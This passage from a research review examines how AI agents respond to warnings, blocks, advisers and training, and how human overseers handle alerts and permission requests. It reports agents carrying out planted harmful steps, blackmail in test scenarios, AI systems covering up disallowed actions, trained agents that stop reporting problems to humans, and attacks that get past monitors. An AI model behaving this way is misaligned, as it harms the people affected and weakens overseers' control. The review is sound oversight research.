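| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 82.8% | 0.89 / 76.7% | 0.72 / 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 50.8% | 0.96 / 91.1% | 0.88 / 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94.4% | 0.82 / 71.1% | 0.74 / 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 / 32.5% | 0.72 / 30.0% | 0.62 / 27.5% |
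| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 55.6% | 0.87 / 78.6% | 0.53 / 32.5% |
| Average | 0.76 / 65.5% | 0.85 / 67.4% | 0.75 / 52.4% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Average accuracy rose by two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B gained 40 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 23. The other five models lost between 2.5 and 23 points, so Elkoussy and Perez's own accuracy figures do not support their claim that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures.

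DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant but less accurate with block-and-warn. Without intervention, it usually found the right answer but did not follow the prescribed order, and it passed only 15 percent of the checks on the full sequence of calls. With block-and-warn, it passed 66 percent of these checks, but the share of its calls with exactly the right inputs fell from 96 to 76 percent, and its accuracy fell too. The interruptions may have made the model lose track of where it was in the sequence.

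Soft-block gave the lowest accuracy for five models and the lowest compliance for three. Scoring partly explains this, because ending a run early leaves required steps undone, and each counts as a violation. In a real deployment, an overseer might be glad that the run had ended. Nothing in this benchmark could cause harm, so the experiment measures how much stopping a run lowers the scores, but not how much harm it could prevent.

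Under block-and-warn, agents could override a block by repeating the call, but they did so after only 2.4 percent of about 135,000 warnings. This figure has the same weakness as an acceptance rate, because the software counted a warning as heeded if the agent changed anything about its next call, even if the new call broke the rule again. Gemma-4-26B alone received about 96,000 warnings, more than 260 per run, and was counted as heeding most of them, but its accuracy still fell slightly.

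Elkoussy and Perez did not test warning the agent while letting its call go ahead, so their results cannot separate the effect of the warning's words from the effect of the temporary block.

They also tried training instead of warnings, using the compliance score as part of the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the full set of tasks, its accuracy rose from 13 to 57 percent, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its calls per run fell from 50 to about 9. But on one practice task with nested loops, accuracy fell from 86 to 14 percent, apparently because the model now attempted the whole procedure and failed at it.

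### Verdicts that stop the run

In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) varied only what happened after a warning. An agent wrote a plan for a task, and the experimental software inserted a harmful step. The agent's own model then reviewed the plan and could flag it as unsafe. In the advisory setting, the software recorded the flag and continued the run, while in the enforcement setting, any flag ended the run. Wang calls the difference in outcomes the "enforcement gap".

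In a mixed set of models, the agents carried out the harmful goal in 48.3 percent of 203 runs when the flag was advisory and in 10.8 percent of 194 runs when it was binding. Wang repeated the comparison with five commercial models on 200 tasks. Over 11,414 runs, the rate was 58.0 percent with an advisory flag and 5.3 percent with a binding one.

With enforcement on, four of the five models in the larger comparison carried out the harmful goal in 1 percent of runs or fewer, but xAI's Grok-4.3 still did so in 31.7 percent. Its reviews often contained no verdict that the software could recognize, so there was nothing to enforce. An older model, Grok-4, had the same problem on a different set of tasks, where enforcement lowered its rate only from 76.8 to 47.3 percent. Making advice binding therefore works only if the adviser gives a clear verdict. Wang trained a small model to interpret unclear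 reviews. It worked well overall, but it stopped every harmless task that had one type of unclear review.

Reflection alone did not return any of the 217 runs Wang followed to a clean plan, even after ten rounds of review and revision. But the software put the harmful step back after every revision, so an agent could not get rid of it even if it took its own warning seriously. The experiment therefore compares a stop with a warning that had little chance to work. About half of the planted attacks failed in the advisory setting of the mixed set, but we can't tell whether the warnings contributed to that because the experiment has no setting without a review.

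Wang's results are most useful as evidence about operators. Wang looked at five popular designs and toolkits for building agents and found that none stopped an agent by default when a reviewer flagged its plan. In two of the toolkits, AutoGen and LangChain, the operator would have to write the code that makes a flag stop the agent. An operator could easily install a safety reviewer, see its flags in the records and assume that they stop the agent.

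When its flags were binding, the software wrongly stopped only four of 250 runs on harmless tasks, or 1.6 percent. The plans for all four runs contained cautious language, such as a step to check the user's permission, which the reviewer mistook for a sign of danger. At that rate, an operator running 10,000 harmless tasks a day would have to deal with 160 mistaken stops daily.

These experiments concern harmful steps that someone else planted, so the rates may differ for an agent's own misconduct. The rates also depend on how persistent the attacker is. The best of four defenses, which combined the agent's own review with a comparison against a clean plan, let through 1.1 percent of standard attacks. When Wang allowed the attacker eight attempts, more than half of the attacks got past this defense.

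### After a refusal

Binding rules do not necessarily make agents worse at their work, despite the soft-block results. Kamath and colleagues enforced the policies of their retail and airline companies with software that checked each proposed action against a formal version of the policy, refused any action that violated it, and had the agent propose another. Conformance rose to 100 percent for every model, as it had to, because the software blocked actions using the same formal policy that determined the score. The agents also completed slightly more tasks. Sonnet 4.5 went from 76.5 to 80.5 percent in retail and GPT-5 from 71.0 to 73.6 percent. Because a task counted as complete only if the agent had kept to the policy, some of the gain may come from tasks that the agents used to finish by breaking a rule.

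Much of the difference from soft-block probably comes from what the agent can do after a refusal. Kamath and colleagues sent the agent back to look for a permitted action, while soft-block eventually ended the run. The rules also differed, since a store's policy forbids certain actions and leaves the agent to choose among the rest, whereas Elkoussy and Perez prescribed nearly every step.

How accurately a system identifies violations matters as much as whether it can block them. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, an AI judge that read the written policy and blocked any action it considered a violation. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B kept to the retail policy in 77 percent of tasks, up from 38 percent, but completed only 10 percent of them, down from 26 percent. With the formal checks, the same model completed 53 percent but took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 for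 an unrestricted agent. Hospitals face a similar trade-off with hard stops, which are alerts that clinicians cannot override.

Operators can also offer the agent an alternative before it does anything wrong. In 2025 Francesca Gomez tested Anthropic's blackmail scenario with added measures that companies use with human employees who might become a risk. One was an escalation channel that let the agent report its concern and get a pause and an independent review. This channel reduced the average blackmail rate across ten models from about 39 percent to just over 1 percent. Adding a compliance bulletin to the agent's email lowered it a little further.

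This is a larger effect than instructions alone had in Anthropic's study, though the two studies used different sets of models. But the channel was more than advice. It promised to halt the decision the agent objected to, which gave the agent a harmless way to achieve part of its goal. An operator that offers such a channel has to review the reports agents send through it. If agents could learn that nobody reads their reports, the channel might lose its effect.

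### Newer models

More capable models follow ordinary rules more often, as the two commercial models did compared with Qwen3-32B in the retail tasks. But they don't always comply more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger than Gemma-4-31B and far more accurate without intervention, yet it complied less. Even Qwen3.5-397B, which got almost every answer right, failed 38 percent of the checks on the full sequence of calls.

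Wang tested two pairs of successive models. In the advisory setting on 200 tasks, GPT-5.5 carried out the harmful goal in 48 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 61 percent. Grok-4.3 did so in 62 percent and Grok-4 in 83 percent. Both newer models did better when nothing enforced the flag, but with enforcement on, Grok-4.3 did far worse than Grok-4 because its verdicts were harder to read. An operator that replaces a model with its successor should therefore test the whole arrangement again. Wang ran these experiments in May and June 2026, and the rates may differ for models released since.

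### Why partial compliance fails in long tasks

A warning that prevents most violations can still leave a high risk over a whole task. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of breaking a serious rule at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one violation in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance per step. Over 50 steps, this gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent.

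If a warning cuts the violation rate by four fifths, from 2 percent per step to 0.4 percent, the chance of at least one violation over 50 steps is still 18 percent. If a block instead stops all but one in a hundred attempts, the rate falls to 0.02 percent per step and the chance over 50 steps to 1 percent.

The difference matters more as tasks get longer. The warned agent's chance of at least one violation reaches the original 64 percent after about 250 steps, so the warning lets the operator run a task five times as long at the same risk. At 500 steps, the chance is 87 percent for the warned agent and nearly 10 percent even for the blocked agent, so an operator with very long tasks would need a better block or some way to undo the damage.

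Real violations are unlikely to be independent. If nearly all of them occur in a few difficult tasks, most tasks will be safe without any warning, and the figure of 64 percent is too high. The calculation also treats all violations as equally bad. A warning that prevents four fifths of violations may be enough for a minor rule if the agent can correct its mistakes, but even one failure is unacceptable when the action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

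False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a block stops one in 200 harmless steps, it will interrupt 22 percent of 50-step tasks in which the agent does nothing wrong. An operator that finds this too disruptive may loosen the block or switch it off, and an experiment on the agent alone cannot measure how often that happens.

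## Experiments on which advice AI agents follow

Operators need to know how their agents respond to bad advice as well as good, because an agent that follows every warning will also follow mistaken ones. Most of the experiments on reminders and blocks gave agents well-founded warnings. Other researchers have varied the quality of the advice or how authoritative the adviser appeared, and developers have tried to train agents to use good judgment.

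### Helpful and malicious advisers

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, had one AI model advise another. The first version of their study, from February, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goals. Models that solved the puzzles well did not necessarily notice when an adviser was misleading them. A revised version from October added three tasks closer to real work:

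- In web navigation, the agent followed links to find a safe download of a video game demo without installing a virus.
- In online shopping, it chose among listings for products such as cars and computers.
- In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, some of which were dangerous.

GPT-5 acted as the adviser and wrote the agent a short argument either for the best option (helpful advice) or against it (malicious advice). Malicious advice could sound like a security review. In one code-merging task, the adviser told the agent to reject the safe change, saying attackers could bypass its check. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over six models.

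| Condition | Web navigation | Shopping | Code merging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 79 | 68 | 67 | 71 |
| Malicious adviser | 29 | 22 | 41 | 31 |
| Malicious adviser, awareness prompt | 54 | 50 | 42 | 49 |
| Malicious adviser, vigilance harness | 71 | 67 | 63 | 67 |
| Helpful adviser | 83 | 92 | 98 | 91 |
| Helpful adviser, awareness prompt | 63 | 72 | 93 | 76 |
| Helpful adviser, vigilance harness | 67 | 72 | 83 | 74 |

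Without a defense, malicious advice lowered the agents' scores by 41 percentage points and helpful advice raised them by 20. The figures for individual models are rough because there were only four web tasks and ten of each other kind. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved none of the four web tasks with a malicious adviser, but its code-merging score fell by only 10 points.

The agents could judge the advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked the same models to rate the outcome of each advised action from −1 to 1, the ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. But the agents apparently did not judge the advice unless asked. In the cheap-talk model, a decision-maker discounts advice from someone whose aims differ from its own. These agents discounted such advice far too little, even when it was plainly against their interest.

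### Two defenses and their price

The awareness prompt was a short addition to the agent's instructions. It told the agent that a recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. The prompt recovered 18 points under malicious advice, but almost none in code merging.

The fuller method, which Robinson and colleagues call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's arguments away from the agent's own reasoning. It makes three separate requests to the model. The first extracts the action that the adviser recommends. The second rates the outcome of that action from −1 to 1, without the advice in the request, to give a value *v*. The third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The harness then compares the agent's ability at the task, τ, with its current trust in the adviser, λ. It uses the agent's own choice if τ is larger and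 the adviser's recommendation if λ is larger.

Trust starts at 0.5 and moves after each rating. With the settings in the experiment, the update after the first rating simplifies to

λ = 0.5 + 0.25 × *v* × |*v*|

An agent that solves 70 percent of tasks alone has τ = 0.7, so a new adviser can overrule it only if *v* is above about 0.89. Helpful advice was often rated lower. Its average rating was 0.92 in code merging but 0.65 in shopping, which probably explains why the harness kept more of the benefit of good advice in code merging. If the operator sets τ to 0.2, trust cannot fall below τ after one rating, and the agent follows all advice. With that setting, the agents solved every shopping and code-merging task with a helpful adviser and none with a malicious one.

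Both defenses made agents ignore good advice as well as bad. With the harness, helpful advice was worth only about 3 points more than no advice at all. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the adviser is right. If *q* is the share of advice that is helpful, the expected solve rates are

without a defense: 0.306 + 0.605*q*

with the harness: 0.669 + 0.070*q*

Agents would solve the same share of tasks with the harness as without a defense when *q*, the probability that the monitor is right, is about 0.68. If the monitor is right 95 percent of the time, they would solve 88 percent of tasks without a defense and 74 percent with the harness. If it is right half the time, they would solve 61 percent without a defense and 70 percent with the harness. The awareness prompt is never the best choice on these averages, although it is cheaper to run than the harness.

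This calculation counts all failures equally. An operator that considers a virus much worse than an unfinished task should require a more reliable adviser before leaving its agents undefended. The advisers in the experiment were also extreme, since each knew the right answer and always argued for it or always argued against it. An honest monitor that sometimes errs may argue for its mistakes less cleverly.

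The harness works only where the agent can judge the advised action for itself. In Sokoban, where the models rated bad moves less accurately, the simple prompt protected them better than the harness did. But an adviser is most valuable when it knows something the agent does not. For example, a monitor's warning may look wrong to the agent because it is based on a log the agent cannot see.

### Stated authority

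An agent that cannot judge a piece of advice can still consider the adviser's record. Suppose an agent is 70 percent sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and an independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees. The agent's confidence should fall to about 37 percent, so it should switch. If the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time, the agent should keep its answer with about 61 percent confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared this kind of ideal updating with what models did after learning another model's answer and stated accuracy. The models held too firmly to their first choices in some conditions and gave in too easily to criticism in others.

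Most advice comes without an accuracy figure, and models then respond strongly to how its source is labeled. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a "verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45 to 88 percent of the answers the model had got right without it. In the five models on which they varied the wording, a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers and a verified source the most. In most models, the note also had more effect than a user who claimed to be a domain expert and gave the same wrong answer.

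AI models also follow advice attributed to experts more often than advice attributed to other AI models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that a group of friends, experts or AI models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The group was wrong half the time. On a reading-comprehension test, the models gave the wrong answer in 36.5 percent of cases when nine experts were said to have endorsed it, and in 16 percent when nine AI models were. Without any advice, they answered 10 to 12 percent of these questions wrong, so the AI group had little influence. When one expert and one AI model disagreed, the models seldom changed their original answer, but 81 to 95 percent of their changes were toward the expert's answer.

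An adviser's rank within a profession matters too. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine with advisers of four ranks. One was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54 percent of one set of medical questions correctly without advice. Wrong answers from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 2 points, while wrong answers from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. Correct advice from the physician raised its accuracy by 38 points, but correct advice from the student did not help. The model also became more confident in its errors when the physician endorsed them. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible to this influence as other models. However, they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, which gave the models no chance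 to reason at length, so the test cannot show whether doing so would have protected them.

An operator could probably make agents heed a monitor more by labeling its alerts as verified or as a human expert's view. The label would also make agents heed the monitor's false alarms, and an attacker who can write to a web page or a tool's output can use the same label. In these three studies, models answered questions but did not act on their answers, so the effect on an agent halfway through a task may differ.

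Kumar and Chopra reduced deference to sources by altering a model's internal activity. In Qwen3.5, this cut agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 43 to 5 percent. They did not test whether the altered model still learned from correct sources, so the method may have the same drawback as the vigilance harness. Removing the internal signal for agreement with users reduced deference to sources much less, which suggests that training a model not to flatter users will not make it skeptical of a monitor.

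### Guidance given through training

A developer can also guide an agent before deployment by training it on how it should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop the kind of blackmail Anthropic had found in its 2025 experiment. They measured how often models misbehaved in test scenarios where they could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

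Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that trains a model on its own test can therefore lose the ability to detect remaining misbehavior with that test.

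Several kinds of training did carry over:

- Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Misbehavior on the test fell to about 1 percent, with less than a twentieth of the text that the near-copies had needed for a similar result.
- They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and in a further experiment the benefit of the constitution documents survived later training.
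- They added tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises, although the agent never needed the tools. This produced a small but significant improvement.

The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the dilemma conversations to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no special training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give related evidence that models draw on the reasons in their training documents. They trained models on documents about a specification for their behavior, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different specifications could end up with different values.

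Anthropic's later assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also noted that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey was describing a wider range of training and conduct. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to a limited set of tests, mostly on smaller Claude models, and they warned that other situations could still produce harmful behavior. Anthropic was already using the better methods when Lindsey wrote this update, so it is a reason not to assume that those methods solved the problem.

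### Problems recognized but not reported

Training can also weaken a behavior that nobody meant to change. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to work as an organization, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. All the agents received the same reward, based on the group's results. At ten points during training, the researchers ran each of three scenarios 30 times to see whether the agents would do something harmful and whether they would report it to humans.

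The agents almost always refused to do harm. In the first scenario, none of 2,400 agents took control away from a human committee, though they could have. In the second, at least 99 percent of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, none joined a cyberattack when other agents pressed them to.

Reporting changed much more. At step 50, early in training, agents filed a concern with an independent inspector in every run of the takeover scenario. From step 100 onward, they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7 percent of runs. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of runs with a report fell from 77 percent to zero. For most of that time, agents still considered alerting the humans in nearly every run but decided against it. The share of runs in which any agent considered it dropped to 70 percent only at the end of training.

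In the safety-report scenario, by contrast, the share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68 percent to below 40, returned to 68 and ended at 53, with no significant change overall. A developer that tested the model only once could have concluded either that it usually reports or that it usually does not.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because nothing in the training rewarded it, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not compare the results with those of a single agent trained on the same tasks, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline. The model was well below the frontier in size and training. The scenarios drew on a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

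When oversight relies on voluntary reports, an operator may learn almost nothing from silence. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that something is seriously wrong, and that agents never raise false alarms. If agents report every real problem, hearing nothing lowers that chance to zero. If they report 7 percent of real problems, as in the later takeover runs, it falls only to 9.4 percent. The escalation channel that reduced blackmail in Gomez's experiment has the same weakness, because it can inform the operator only if agents use it.

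If an agent refuses to join a cyberattack but does not report it, other agents may go ahead without the operator knowing. Operators therefore need to test reporting separately from refusal, and repeat the test after further training. They also need some monitoring that does not depend on agents' reports. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting. If the reward does not depend on whether a report is sound, agents may learn to raise needless alarms, and the people who receive them will have to decide which to ignore.

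## Experiments on people who receive alerts they may override

People who receive alarms from AI agents have to decide which ones to act on. Psychologists have long studied how much advice changes people's minds, and hospitals have tested what happens when ignoring a warning takes more effort. More recent experiments put people in charge of AI agents that ask for permission.

### How far people move toward advice

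In the standard laboratory task, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the adviser's influence as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 46. They moved 6 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

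This example is typical. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, cite an average shift of about 30 percent. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the tendency to underweight other people's opinions egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's.

How much this discounting reduces accuracy depends on how the weight people give advice varies around the average. If the participant and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error. Consistently giving the advice a weight of 0.3 still cuts the error by 42 percent, so mild discounting loses little of the benefit. But if seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the average weight is also 0.3, and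 accuracy does not improve, because every final answer is still one person's estimate. According to *Seeking advice*, people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. Someone who must approve or refuse an agent's action cannot choose a point between the two, so an alert about such an action does not provide the benefit of averaging.

The adviser's apparent quality matters most. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets on 17,296 people and found that information suggesting the advice was good or bad was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it overall. Age and gender made no difference. When people had no information about the adviser's quality, they took more advice on subjective and uncertain questions than on factual ones. In the experiments reported in *Receiving other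 people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004), people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more, and people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. This is a problem for oversight, because an expert operator who is badly wrong would then give a correct warning very little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so operators may be slow to heed a monitor again after it raises false alarms.

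People in these experiments relied on advice too little, whereas the AI agents that followed malicious advisers in the study by Robinson and colleagues relied on it too much. But laboratory participants usually have little at stake, and a single piece of advice does not interrupt their work. Clinicians who prescribe drugs by computer, by contrast, may see warnings all day.

### A warning that nearly blocked the order

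*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that comes closest to directly comparing advice with compulsion. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Under the existing policy, a pharmacist telephoned to warn any clinician who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians prescribed them anyway.

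The researchers assigned 985 clinicians to a new computer alert and left 986 with the telephone calls. The alert stopped the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". According to Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, clinicians could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering on the screen that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the on-screen option for only seven alerts.

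The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5 percent) in the telephone group, so clinicians who received the alert reordered the drug about half as often. Strom and Schinnar write in their summary that these clinicians were 88 percent less likely to reorder it, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, which exaggerates the change when most people in the comparison group reorder.

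The trial does not isolate the effect of compulsion, because the alert differed from the phone call in timing and wording as well as force. The ten-minute limit may also have missed clinicians who changed an order after a later call. Only 55 clinicians triggered an alert. Desired responses to the near-block were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

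The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no specific infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without it.

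The alert delayed four treatments, which must be weighed against the orders it changed. At the telephone group's rate, clinicians would have made the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the alert produced roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the changed orders justified the delays, because they had not reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs to see how many were harmed. The trial therefore showed a change in practice but did not establish whether harm fell. Penn Medicine later reported that the hospitals were again relying on a pharmacist's call.

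A companion trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), compared an ordinary passive alert with one that the clinician had to answer. Both warned against prescribing warfarin together with certain painkillers, and neither blocked the order. Clinicians responded as desired to about a quarter of the alerts in both groups. The two trials involved different drugs, so the comparison between them is loose, but it suggests that requiring a phone call has a substantial effect and requiring only a click has little.

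### Alert fatigue

Clinicians override most ordinary drug alerts. In a 2006 systematic review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49 and 96 percent. With the near-block, clinicians reordered the drug after 43 percent of alerts. That is below the review's range, though the studies did not all measure overrides the same way.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to become less attentive to alerts after seeing many of them, especially when most turn out not to matter. It comes partly from tiredness and partly from reasonable learning. If one alert in 50 is important and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a clinician who reads them all spends almost 17 minutes for each useful warning. One who clicks through them saves nearly all that time and is right 49 times out of 50, but also dismisses the important alert, because it looks like the others.

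An override rate therefore cannot show whether people are using alerts badly. An expert who read every alert in this example and always decided correctly would override 98 percent of them. A hospital needs to know what share of the important alerts its clinicians override. To measure that, someone has to judge each alert independently or plant some alerts whose correct answer is known.

### Permission requests from AI agents

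Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its original default mode, it asked the user before doing either and could not proceed without permission. This put the user in a stronger position than a clinician who receives an ordinary alert.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like clinicians' override rates, these figures don't show how carefully people reviewed the requests, because most requests are harmless.

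Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through requests faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

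Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an AI classifier that can block actions. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers that month. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had allowed. Having these testers review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

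The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its agents could run with fewer interruptions. Anthropic was more cautious in its March post. It reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it called the new mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Such people are probably uncommon, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance.

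*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but allows whatever code is in that file to run. Because the reports include only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

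Users examine some decisions more closely, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and a bad plan wastes the user's time. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that experienced developers often assume an agent did what its plan said. Reviewing the plan carefully doesn't protect them if the agent then departs from it.

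### Fewer requests, or better ones

If people approve carelessly because they see too many requests, removing the needless ones should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three approaches with 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

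One group approved or refused every action. For the second, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. Members of the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Design | Requests per person | Share of requests that were for unrequested actions | Share of those that users approved | Unrequested actions blocked |
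|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 40% | 60% |
| AI model filters first | 10.0 | 70% | 46% | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 52% | 67% | 40% |

The filter removed most of the needless requests, and people spent longer on each one that remained, about 12 seconds instead of 8. But they did not block more of the unrequested actions. Alert fatigue cannot easily explain this, since the whole task took about 11 minutes. Some participants may have liked what the assistant proposed, so their approvals were not necessarily mistakes. In the first group, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21 percent let the assistant announce publicly that they were traveling.

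The rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

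People respond far better when something has visibly failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The programmers readily recognized these faults, but they also could not hand in the work until the checks passed. In other tasks, the checks passed despite a fault, and the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

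A visible failure may have made participants more careful for a short while. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a faultless task in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the results give operators little reason to expect one alarm to keep a supervisor vigilant for the rest of the day.

### A veto that becomes a ritual

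Anthropic's testers had the power to stop every dangerous command, but they let 86 percent through. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the testers had formal authority, but the agent had most of the real authority. In this kind of ritual approval, a person reviews the command and the record shows that they agreed, but the agent does what it would have done anyway. An operator that counts approvals as evidence of human control would see no problem in that record.

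Many developers who review code carefully still approve some of an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code and reviewing actions protect against different things, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

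Among developers who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Familiarity may still explain part of the gap, but the result does not support the idea that warning staff about incidents will make them check more. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were more careful about several risky kinds of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

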